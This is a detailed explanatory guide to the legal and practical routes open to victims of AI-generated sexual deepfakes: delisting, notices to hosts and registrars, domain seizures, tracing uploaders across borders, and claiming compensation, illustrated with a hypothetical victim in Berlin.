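Platforms often remove sexual or fraudulent fakes before anyone has to enforce an order. One company in the January case deleted the content as soon as it received advance notice of the lawsuit. In Ramdev's 2026 case, X had already suspended 14 of the 16 accounts he complained about because they broke its terms, and 27 other links were no longer accessible by the hearing. American companies also send lawyers to Delhi. An August order of the Delhi High Court (2026) lists lawyers for Google and for Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, and also for the messaging app Telegram.

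Platforms still more often geo-block content than remove it worldwide when it breaks only national law. In August 2026, YouTube told the Delhi High Court that it had blocked a video about Hindu deities only in India because the question of worldwide orders was still pending, according to Live Law (2026).

Companies resist most when the complaint is about reputation. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says the company routinely contests defamation complaints based on the DSA or the GDPR if it thinks they threaten free expression. Those complaints are notices rather than court orders, but the resistance is another reason to describe a sexual fake as an intimate image rather than a false statement.

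How long a case takes depends mostly on whether the platform fights it. The Delhi creators got their order about three months after finding the videos. In Austria, five months passed between the politician's letter to Facebook and the first interim order, and the EU ruling came more than three years after the post. In Germany, the loser normally pays both sides' costs, which a statutory tariff sets at roughly €5,000 in total for a first-instance claim that the court values at €10,000. In the US, each side usually pays its own lawyers, and a contested case can cost many times that amount.

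### The woman in Berlin

One of the ten copies still online is on a US-run platform, where her cousin in Toronto can watch it. Berlin is clearly the better place to sue over that copy. The centre of her life is there, she can choose German law, and the defendant would be the platform's Irish company, so a German judgment could be enforced against it. Her lawyer would ask for worldwide deletion of the video and of identical or equivalent copies.

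The platform would have two serious arguments. It might say that the German breach has ended, because nobody in Germany can see this copy without a VPN. It might also say that the Irish company doesn't run the service for viewers in Canada. Facebook's Irish company, for example, served only users outside the US and Canada at the time of the Austrian case. She could reply that the harm to her privacy occurs in Berlin wherever the viewers are. She could also name the American company as a second defendant, though serving the court papers would then take longer. An urgent order is unlikely, because German courts expect claimants to apply within weeks of discovering the problem, and she has known about this copy for months. An ordinary case could easily last a year.

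If she sued the platform in California, she would not have to enforce a foreign judgment, but the court would probably dismiss her case under section 230 before considering the video. The Take It Down Act gives her no right to sue the platform. Suing in California would make more sense against an uploader who lives there.

Her lawyer first sends the platform a warning letter with a draft of the Berlin claim. If the platform deletes the copy worldwide two weeks later, perhaps because its own rules ban the video and it doesn't want to risk a precedent, she avoids a lawsuit and has spent a few hundred euros on the letter.

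A Berlin court could probably hear her claim against the nine pornographic sites, particularly if the videos carry her name, but she doesn't know who runs most of them or where the operators keep their money.

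## Acting against sites that ignore notices

An operator who ignores every notice still relies on other companies to host the site, deliver its pages, register its domain name and process its payments. A victim can write to each of these companies. Some can take the site offline, but the operator can usually switch to another provider.

| Service | What it can do | How to find out which company it is | How the operator can recover |
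|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Drop the page from its results | Google and Bing cover most searches | Publish the page at a new address |
| Hosting provider | Make the customer delete the video, or switch off the server | Look up who owns the server's internet address | Move the files to another host |
| Content delivery network, which passes pages from the server to visitors | Stop serving the site, or name its host | The same lookup | Use another network or none |
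| Registrar, which sells site names | Suspend the name | Look up the name's registration record | Buy a new name elsewhere |
| Registry, which runs all names with one ending, such as .com | Redirect or lock the name, usually on a court order | The ending of the address | Take a name with a different ending |
| Payment company or advertising network | Close the operator's account | Logos on the payment page, labels on the adverts | Take cryptocurrency or use a less careful network |
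| App store | Remove the app | The app's page in the store | Send users to a website |
| Internet provider | Block the site for its own customers, usually on an order | Only matters country by country | Open copies at other addresses |

### Finding the companies

The victim can ask a friend or lawyer to do the research so she doesn't have to keep visiting the site. A free WHOIS service shows the registration record for any site name, including the registrar and usually an address for reporting abuse, but seldom the owner. The record for CFAKE.com, for example, listed only a privacy service, according to the affidavit attached to the U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026).

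A second lookup shows which company owns the internet address the site appears to use. If that company is a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, the real host is probably hidden behind it. Lookup tools may also name WordPress, but anyone can install that software on their own server, so its developers often have no control over the site.

Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) summarises the best survey of these suppliers. Sarah Morgan of Lancaster University and two colleagues checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites with sexual fakes, 38 of which carried little else. The team's software made 43 identifications of hosting companies for those 38 sites, and 33 were of Cloudflare, though in some cases Cloudflare may only have hidden the real host. Google had issued the security certificates of 31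 of the 38 sites and accounted for 20 of the 40 identifications of advertising services. The team chose sites with recognisable celebrities, and sites that specialise in private individuals may use other suppliers.

### Delisting

Search engines are a sensible place to start, because they can delist a page without the site's cooperation. Google and Bing both have forms for reporting sexual fakes. Google normally applies its own rules in every country, but it applies delistings under EU data protection law only to searches made from Europe. It therefore makes sense for victims to use the form for sexual fakes first.

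Search engines publish little about the results. Google said in July 2024 that changes to its ranking had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70 per cent in searches for such fakes. Microsoft reported that by the end of August 2024 it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's image search that matched StopNCII's fingerprints. Neither figure measures how many victims' requests the company accepted. The Michigan study of copyright notices, in which Google delisted 87 per cent of the reported addresses of private images within a week, remains the best guide.

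The sites are still easy to find. Morgan's team found 34 of the 38 dedicated sites within the first two pages of Google results, though they searched for words from the sites' names, not for the women shown. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an earlier test that was closer to what a victim's colleague might do. The researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 searches on 100 public figures. When she added "deepfake" to the name, more than 99 per cent of the searches returned a site with deepfake pornography on the first page.

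Search results can also remain after a page has been taken down. Shultz still found 47 results from one seized domain more than a month after the seizure. Google has a separate tool for outdated results, which anyone can use once the page is gone.

### Writing to hosts, networks and registrars

A hosting provider is the most useful company to write to after the search engines, because it holds the file. If it only rents out the server, it may be unable to delete one video and will probably pass the complaint to its customer. The letter should therefore ask for a result:

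> Your customer at [site name] publishes an AI-generated sexual video of me at [web address]. I did not consent to it. The operator has ignored my notices of [dates]. Please have the video deleted or disable access to it, and tell me what you have done. If you do not host this site, please tell me who does.

Cloudflare, a content delivery network, generally forwards complaints to the host and may also send them to the site's operator, so a lawyer should sign them for the victim. Victims shouldn't expect Cloudflare to drop a customer. Its transparency report for the first half of 2025, which Novaknown cites, lists no voluntary terminations of domains. The company does cut off some sites, since a separate category lists 1,475 terminations over child sexual abuse.

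Registrars are less likely to help, because ICANN, which coordinates internet names, requires them to act on phishing and malware but not on unlawful images. A registrar may still suspend a name if the site breaks the registrar's terms. The American registrar Namecheap had registered 27 of the 88 sites in the Morgan survey, so its terms are worth checking.

A registrar can't remove a single page, so cutting off a site also cuts off any lawful material on it. Fifty of the 88 sites carried sexual fakes alongside other material, some of it presumably lawful. For those sites, the victim should ask the host to deal with the video. This concern carries little weight for a site that exists to publish such fakes.

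### Payments, adverts, apps and blocking

Payment companies can make a site less profitable, though they can't delete its files. In August 2025, American state attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of sexual fakes and the tools that make them, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025). Mastercard's rules already require adult sites to hold documented consent from everyone shown. A victim can send the card company the site's address and a screenshot of its payment page, without buying anything.

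She can report adverts in the same way. Google told reporters that it could not investigate the Morgan findings without the names of the sites, and a victim can supply at least one. But many of these sites are free, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) point out in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that operators who lose mainstream payment or advertising services often switch to cryptocurrency or fringe networks.

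App stores matter mainly because they distribute tools for making fakes. A 2026 investigation described by Ding and colleagues found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make people in photos appear undressed. The companies removed dozens of them after press coverage. Removing apps may prevent some new fakes, but it does not take down a video on a website.

Internet providers can block a site in their own country, and regulators in South Korea and Singapore can require them to do so. In Germany, copyright owners can ask a court for a blocking order if nothing else works, but people whose likeness has been misused do not seem to have an equivalent option. A court would also hesitate to block a large site over one video.

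### How a domain seizure works

A domain name is a site's address, such as example.com. When somebody types it, their computer uses a chain of directories to find which server to contact. Verisign, a company in Virginia, runs the directory at the top of the chain for every .com name, so an American judge can give it orders even if the site's owner, registrar and server are all abroad.

In the CFAKE case, the procedure began with a tip from the Italian police. It then went as follows:

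1. In February 2026 a US agent interviewed a woman who confirmed that the site's images of her were fake and that she had not consented.
2. On 5 June a judge in New Jersey found probable cause that the two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, had been used for crimes under the Take It Down Act.
3. The warrant told Verisign to point both names at servers chosen by the government, and to lock them so that nobody could transfer or change them.
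4. Visitors then saw a notice of the seizure instead of the site.

The affidavit described an interview with one woman to support the whole seizure, so a single victim's statement can matter a great deal. The judge didn't need to know who owned the site.

The Justice Department says its seizure of websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women was the first domain seizure under the Act. French police arrested a man in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency, using evidence that the Americans had shared under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with four million views a month.

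Seizing a domain name leaves the site's files on the server, so the operator can register another name with a different ending and point it at the same server. An American warrant is not directly binding on a registry in, say, Russia, though it could bind an American registrar or host. The arrest and the loss of money therefore probably hurt CFAKE more than the loss of its domain name.

Such power over foreign sites can also be abused. In 2011 the US seized the .com and .org addresses of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to sports broadcasts, although Spanish courts had found it lawful. The government returned them in 2012 without proving its case, and the site had kept running under other domain names in the meantime. Victims of sexual fakes have a much stronger claim than football leagues, but site owners still lose their domain names before anyone has heard their side.

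### The Manhattan seizures

On 14 September 2026 Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized 12 more domains under a court order. The sites published and sold sexual fakes of about 1,200 people, mostly women in public life, according to the office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). The office called the seizure the largest known of its kind.

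Bragg relied on a New York law that has covered sexual deepfakes since 2023. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that he said his office could help anyone whose image was posted without consent, "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan". He set no condition about where the victim lives, so a woman in Berlin can reasonably contact the office's Cyber Crime Bureau (+1 212 335 9600), although prosecutors choose their own cases and may put victims in New York first.

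There seem to be no reports that CFAKE has returned. The Manhattan DA's office did not release the names of the 12 sites it took down (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*), so people outside the investigation cannot easily check whether those sites have returned. Bragg would not say whether arrests would follow. His office promised to watch for the same sites under new domains, which suggests it expects some operators to try this.

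### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual fakes, had more than 650,000 users when it closed in early May 2025. Its operators wrote that a "critical service provider", which they did not name, had permanently ended its service and that they had lost too much data to continue. Journalists from Canada, Germany and the group Bellingcat had been investigating who ran the site, and Congress had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. Either could have prompted the provider to act.

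The closure appears to be permanent. It removed in one step a library that the women shown there would have needed thousands of notices to clear, though not the copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere. The activity may also have moved to other sites.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, an anonymous forum, and they left the other two unnamed to avoid advertising them. They counted weekly posts in the sections where people share or request sexual fakes. To estimate how many posts there would have been if the House of Representatives had not passed the Act on 28 April 2025, they used a method called synthetic control. They compared each section with a weighted average of other pornographic sections of the same site that had closely matched it before the vote. The difference after that date is the estimated effect.

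They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected. If few or none showed a gap as unusual as that of the section studied, chance is a less likely explanation. The p-value in the table is the share of sections, including the one studied, with a result at least as extreme.

| Site and section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week | p-value for posts |
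|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 | 0.020 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | Not estimated | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | Not estimated | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Contributors are anonymous | 0.100 |

The 4chan result's p-value of 0.1 was the lowest possible with only nine other sections for comparison, so it does not by itself mean the result is weak. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section studied, 86 per cent were requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

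The increases are large enough to show that these sites did not shrink along with MrDeepFakes. The cause is much less certain, because the House vote and the closure came seven days apart and weekly counts can't separate their effects. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept this and treat the two as one event, although in some summaries they attribute the increase to the Act alone.

Other causes are possible. Site A began to diverge from its comparison in mid-March, around a British deadline for platforms to assess illegal content and weeks before the House vote. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April. AI image tools were also spreading quickly that year, which would increase posts in the AI sections without affecting the other pornography used for comparison. The researchers did not follow individual users from MrDeepFakes to the other sites, so the evidence that people moved is indirect.

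The study also provides no evidence about the 48-hour rule, because platforms had no duty to remove images under the Act until May 2026, eight months after the data end. Even the criminal part took effect only three weeks after the House vote, and no court sentenced anybody under it during the period studied.

Both sites carry sexual fakes, but the researchers noticed that they handled complaints differently. Site A had no removal process and seemed to ignore copyright notices. It used several mirror sites, registrars and companies, many of them linked to Belize. Site B published contact details and a list of more than 700 people and businesses whose material it had agreed not to host. A polite request to Site B may well work, but a victim depicted on Site A would do better to go straight to the search engines.

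### Acting earlier in the chain

If activity moves when a site closes, it may be more effective to act against whatever makes the fakes easy to produce. American law mostly does not do this. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on sexual fakes and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies, while the rest concentrated on individuals. Minnesota's later ban on undressing tools also targets companies.

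Suing the makers of undressing tools has had some success. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office reported in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (June 2025) that a lawsuit had taken ten undressing sites offline, and that one company had accepted a permanent ban and paid $100,000. But ISD's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 such sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier, and attributes this partly to the mainstream companies that still supply them.

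*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines how people learn to make fakes, using 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one in reply. Guides and files were much more useful to users. Linked guides led to 156 small add-on files, each of which teaches an image model to reproduce a particular woman. The files covered 141 celebrities.

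The researchers suggest acting against the people who teach others to make fakes. They wrote just 1.3 per cent of the posts, but of 71 named users who started out in other roles and later posted fakes, 40 had first been in contact with a teacher. Targeting teachers is plausible, though 71 people are a small group on a forum where over 95 per cent of posts are anonymous. Users already keen to make fakes would also have been more likely to seek out a teacher.

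The researchers also recommend pressure on file-sharing services, payment companies and sites that host AI models. In spring 2025, Civitai, a large model library, banned models that imitate real people. Users promptly copied more than 5,000 models to another library, Hugging Face. Mentions of tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers think may be a sign of displacement. But their data begin only after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with earlier levels.

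Many Reddit users advertised undressing apps because they earned free credits for each new customer. When the most heavily promoted app changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel rewards and credits, mentions of it fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints. This is only one app, and some users moved to others, but the drop suggests that an app store or payment company could reduce the advertising by making these rewards harder to pay.

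None of this helps somebody whose fake is already online, but it is a reason for regulators and companies to put more effort into tools and money while victims continue to use delisting and notices to hosts.

### The woman in Berlin

Suppose the warning letter persuaded the US-run platform to delete its last copy. Three of the 12 copies on pornographic sites are gone, leaving nine.

She reports the nine addresses to Google and Bing as sexual fakes. Both delist them within two weeks, so a colleague who searches for her name no longer finds the video there. A friend will check the nine pages once a month by opening the saved links instead of searching.

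Her lawyer finds that seven of the nine sites use Cloudflare, which forwards the complaints and names the hosts. Four of the nine have hosts in the EU and five elsewhere. The French trusted flagger's removal rates would predict five or six removals, but the more cooperative sites have already deleted the video, so she should expect fewer from those that remain. Two of the EU hosts make their customers take it down. A week later, one of those sites moves to a host outside the EU and puts the video back at a new address. Her friend notices and reports the new address to the search engines.

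One of the remaining sites, which the uploader on the Chinese app had advertised, has a .com name, sells sexual fakes of well-known women and takes card payments. Her lawyer reports it to the card companies and sends the Manhattan office the evidence and her signed statement that the video is fake and that she did not consent. If prosecutors are already investigating the site, her statement could help them even if nobody replies.

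Eight of the 40 copies are still online, all of them on pornographic sites.

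## Identifying the maker and claiming compensation

Every account leaves some records with the platform, and a court or the police can often obtain them. Whether the records lead to a person depends mostly on how careful the uploader was and how soon somebody requests them. Even if they identify the uploader, someone else may have made the impersonation.

### What the platform knows

A platform usually has the email address or phone number behind an account, the IP addresses it logged in from (numbers that identify internet connections) and the time of each login. It also has payment details if the uploader bought adverts. An IP address doesn't identify a person, so a second request has to go to the internet provider, which can look up which customer had that address at the time. That customer may not be the uploader, since the bill could be in the name of a parent or landlord.

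These records don't last. Reddit promises to delete most IP addresses after 100 days. German internet providers often keep a record of who had which address for only about a week. In December 2025 Germany's justice ministry proposed making them keep it for three months, so a lawyer should check whether that has become law.

Tracing an uploader often fails if they used a VPN, because the platform has the VPN company's IP address instead of the uploader's, and many VPN companies promise customers that they keep no record of who used it. A lawyer should still ask for every login since the account opened, because one login from home without the VPN may be enough to identify the uploader. A recovery phone number or a username that the uploader uses elsewhere can also help.

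The victim's lawyer can ask the platform to preserve its records, but the platform may be free to ignore the request. US authorities can require an American company to keep existing records for 90 days by sending a formal request, which they can renew once. This is another reason to contact the police in the first week.

### Court orders that name an uploader

| Route | Lawsuit needed first? | Main limit |
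|---|---|---|
| US copyright subpoena (section 512(h)) | No | The victim must own the copyright and may use the name only to protect it |
| US court help for a foreign case (28 U.S.C. 1782) | No, but she must realistically plan one abroad | The judge may refuse |
| US lawsuit against "John Doe" | Yes | Cost, and she needs a valid claim under the law the court applies |
| Disclosure order in Ireland, England and many other common-law countries | No | She normally pays the platform's legal costs |
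| German disclosure order | No | It covers subscriber details, and only for certain crimes |

The copyright subpoena is the cheapest way to identify the maker. The copyright owner gives a US court clerk a copy of the takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement of purpose, and the clerk issues the subpoena without a judge reviewing the case. It works against companies that store the post, but appeal courts have refused to apply it to internet providers that only carry traffic. A victim may therefore get the poster's IP address this way but need a different order to get the customer's name from the internet provider.

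Section 1782 works better for victims outside the US because it doesn't depend on copyright. Somebody who plans to sue in Berlin can ask the federal court where the platform is based, often in northern California, to order the platform to hand over account records. Japanese claimants have used this route many times to identify anonymous posters. US law stops platforms from giving private parties the content of messages, so a claimant should expect only account details and login records.

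In a John Doe lawsuit, the claimant sues an unknown person and asks for early access to records that might reveal the person's name. Nibi's *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion to Expedite Discovery* (2024) is an example from a case about the theft of $4 million in cryptocurrency. The victim of a fake can use the same method if they have a claim in an American court.

In Ireland the equivalent is a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after an English case from 1974. It requires a company that was innocently involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. These orders matter to victims all over Europe because several of the big platforms run their European services from Dublin. In Germany, a court can order a platform to disclose details such as a name and email address if the post amounts to one of certain listed crimes. These include defamation, which should cover a sexual fake that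 viewers take for real.

All these orders can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. In 2022 a federal judge in California rejected a copyright subpoena against an anonymous Twitter account that had used photos to mock a billionaire. Stanford Law School's *NY Appellate Court Protects Anonymous Speech Following Juelsgaard Clinic Brief* describes a similar result for a blogger whom a company had tried to identify through Google. Reddit, Yelp and four other companies supported the blogger. Courts protect critics well when they require evidence of a wrong before identifying anyone. This requirement should rarely stop the victim of a sexual fake, who can show the judge the video and swear that it is false.

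### Police in two countries

Police can demand records at no cost to the victim, but they normally have no power over a company abroad. The traditional solution is mutual legal assistance, in which one country asks another to collect evidence for it. A request typically passes from a prosecutor through a ministry to the foreign authorities, who may need an order from their own judge. Fathima's *Across Nations, Across Identities* cites an Interpol finding that such requests can take months. By then the platform may have deleted the records.

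Three sets of rules are meant to make this faster, and they treat AI fakes differently.

**The Budapest Convention** of 2001 covers the US, Britain and nearly all EU countries. Its rules on evidence apply to any crime with electronic evidence, so they can cover an AI fake if national law makes it a crime. The convention doesn't itself make intimate image abuse a crime. Police can use its 24-hour contact network to have data in another country preserved for at least 60 days while a formal request for it follows. The French arrest in the CFAKE case relied on evidence shared under this treaty.

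**The UN Cybercrime Convention**, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has an article on intimate images. Fathima describes the treaty as addressing deepfakes, but the article defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" that was private when it was made. An AI fake records nothing that happened in private, so it probably falls outside that definition. The treaty also requires countries to share evidence of other serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years, but publishing a sexual fake of an adult carries at most two years under the US Take It Down Act. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and does not seem to have them yet. Fathima notes that the US has not ratified it.

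**The EU's e-Evidence Regulation**, which applies from 18 August 2026, looks the most useful. A prosecutor in one EU country can order a company's representative in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Orders for data that only identifies a user can concern any crime. The regulation also covers American companies that offer services in the EU, because they have to appoint a representative there. Victims cannot issue orders themselves, and there seem to be no figures yet on how often prosecutors use them for fakes. An order can't recover data the company has already deleted.

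A platform's cooperation can be decisive. In January 2025 police in Seoul said that the messaging app Telegram had given them user data for the first time, in a case against a ring that had abused and blackmailed more than 200 people, partly with sexual fakes. That November a court sentenced the ring's leader to life in prison. His crimes were far worse than making fakes, and few victims of a single video will get that much police effort.

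If a victim learns or suspects who did it, she should tell the police and her lawyer and not post the name. UN Women warns that women who report this abuse may face defamation lawsuits from their abusers.

### Suing the companies behind the tools

The New Jersey teenager's two lawsuits show that a victim can run into problems even when she knows both the maker and the tool. She first sued the classmate, partly to find out which images he had used. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that because some of her claims rested on child pornography laws, people could refuse to answer questions under the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination.

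Her second lawsuit is against the company behind Clothoff and two people in Minsk, and asks a federal court to shut the app down and have its images deleted. Clothoff says it blocks attempts to make images of minors or of people who haven't consented. She first has to serve the defendants with court papers, and TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reports that finding them has been a challenge. Both Belarus and the British Virgin Islands take part in the Hague system for delivering such papers, but it requires a real address. The app had disappeared from the two main app stores but still worked on the web and through Telegram. There does not seem to be a judgment yet, more than a year after she sued.

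A judge can allow a claimant to deliver court papers by email, but this is risky. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let a doctor serve a defamation claim by email and social media messages, at least until he made a better case for it. Even when a judge allows email, the resulting judgment may later be undone. *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment* (Goldman, 2026) describes a trademark case in which this happened because a spam filter caught the emailed papers. A claimant who wins because the defendant never appeared should keep proof that the papers arrived.

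A city government has had the same trouble. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024. Eighteen months later, it had served eight defendants and was still trying to serve another. It had settled with two and expected to win against at least three more because they had not responded, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Eleven sites had shut down, at least in California. The city attorney, David Chiu, said victims who sue alone face a further difficulty because it's almost impossible to tell which site generated a picture. In June 2026, a group of Pennsylvania families had to sue "several unnamed" AI companies over fakes of at least 59 schoolgirls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

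Known companies are much easier to sue. On 26 March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered X and xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people living in the Netherlands. The claimant was Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online abuse, so no individual woman had to bring the case (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). xAI argued that the users who typed the requests were responsible, but the court held that xAI was the right party to stop Grok because it controlled what Grok could do (Tech Policy Press). The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day (KiprInform, 2026, *Dutch court orders xAI and Grok to stop generating nonconsensual “undressing” images*).

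The order came less than three months after the height of the Grok scandal, but it is provisional, protects people in only one country and awards victims no compensation. Women have sued xAI for compensation in California, and in July a judge let one group remain anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Foreign victims who worry about publicity can cite that decision.

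### What compensation a victim can claim

Since October 2022, US federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses their intimate images without consent. They can claim their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, and the court can let them use a pseudonym. The law has no citizenship requirement. It is doubtful that the law covers AI fakes, because Congress wrote it for real images and it doesn't mention altered ones.

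The DEFIANCE Act would settle that question. It would let victims of sexual fakes sue for $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake is linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. They could sue anyone who knowingly makes such a fake in order to share it, or who distributes or solicits one. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but the House does not seem to have voted on it. For now, American victims rely mostly on state laws. That January, three Arizona women sued several men and companies in state court over sexual videos based on their Instagram posts, according to Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026).

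German courts set the amount of compensation case by case. In 2023 a Düsseldorf court awarded €120,000 to a woman whose former partner had put intimate videos of her online, but awards of a few thousand euros are more typical. If the police find the offender, a victim can also ask the criminal court to award compensation, so she may not need a separate lawsuit.

A victim may be unable to collect even a large award. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman whose former boyfriend had shared intimate pictures of her, but her lawyer did not expect to collect it. Before suing, a victim should find out whether the person has a job, a house or savings in a country that will enforce the judgment. A victim in Berlin would do better to sue an uploader with a salary in Vienna than a company with $10 million in the British Virgin Islands if she can't find out who controls the company.

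### Firms that sell a name or a solution

Some firms that advertise to victims promise to trace the offender. The FTC sued one of them, Digital Forensics Corporation, in October 2026, alleging that it had taken at least $60 million from people facing sexual blackmail. Smalley (2026, *FTC*) reports that a first package cost between $1,499 and $20,000 and was supposed to include the blackmailer's location. The FTC alleges that staff instead changed the settings on the victim's account to block the blackmailer, invented chat transcripts and reused saved coordinates, typically in Nigeria or the Philippines. It also alleges that staff then pressed customers to buy monitoring that the company didn't provide.

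Johnson (2026), in *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services*, describes allegations of a fake Better Business Bureau website for complaints and of Uber drivers paid to post testimonials. If the allegations are true, online reviews would not have warned customers. The court has yet to decide the case.

The FBI's *For-Profit Companies Charging Sextortion Victims for Assistance and Using Deceptive Tactics* lists warning signs, including upfront fees, scare tactics, and advice not to contact the police. According to the limited reporting it cites, some companies that charge victims for help were involved in the blackmail. It recommends going to the police or non-profit organisations, which charge nothing.

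A private firm that offers to identify an uploader has no power to make a platform reveal who owns an account. It can compare usernames and photos, but a careful friend can do that too. If the firm promises a name and home address within days, a victim should ask which court will order the disclosure, which an honest lawyer can answer. Customers outside the US can also complain to the FTC, which can act on American companies' conduct that affects consumers abroad (FTC, 2023).

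### The woman in Berlin

Suppose she reported the video to the Berlin police in the first week, and a prosecutor had the platforms preserve their records before the copies came down. The prosecutor now uses the e-Evidence rules to order one platform's Irish company to hand over its data on the account that posted the earliest copy in her log. The company replies ten days later. Every login came through a VPN, but the account has a recovery phone number, which belongs to a former colleague who has moved to Vienna.

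He admits posting the video and says he paid a stranger on a forum to make it. He has only the stranger's username, and he paid in cryptocurrency. For now, the police cannot identify the maker.

She sues the colleague in a Berlin court, which awards her €8,000. He has a job, and a German judgment is enforceable in Austria, so he pays in instalments. Her lawyer also gets him to sign a promise to delete his files, with a penalty if he posts the video again.

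The two companies that paid for the adverts are less promising to sue. One has an address in Cyprus that is just a mailbox, and the other dissolved in the summer. She gives both names to the police and doesn't sue. The eight copies on pornographic sites are still online, and nothing the colleague signed binds the sites' operators.
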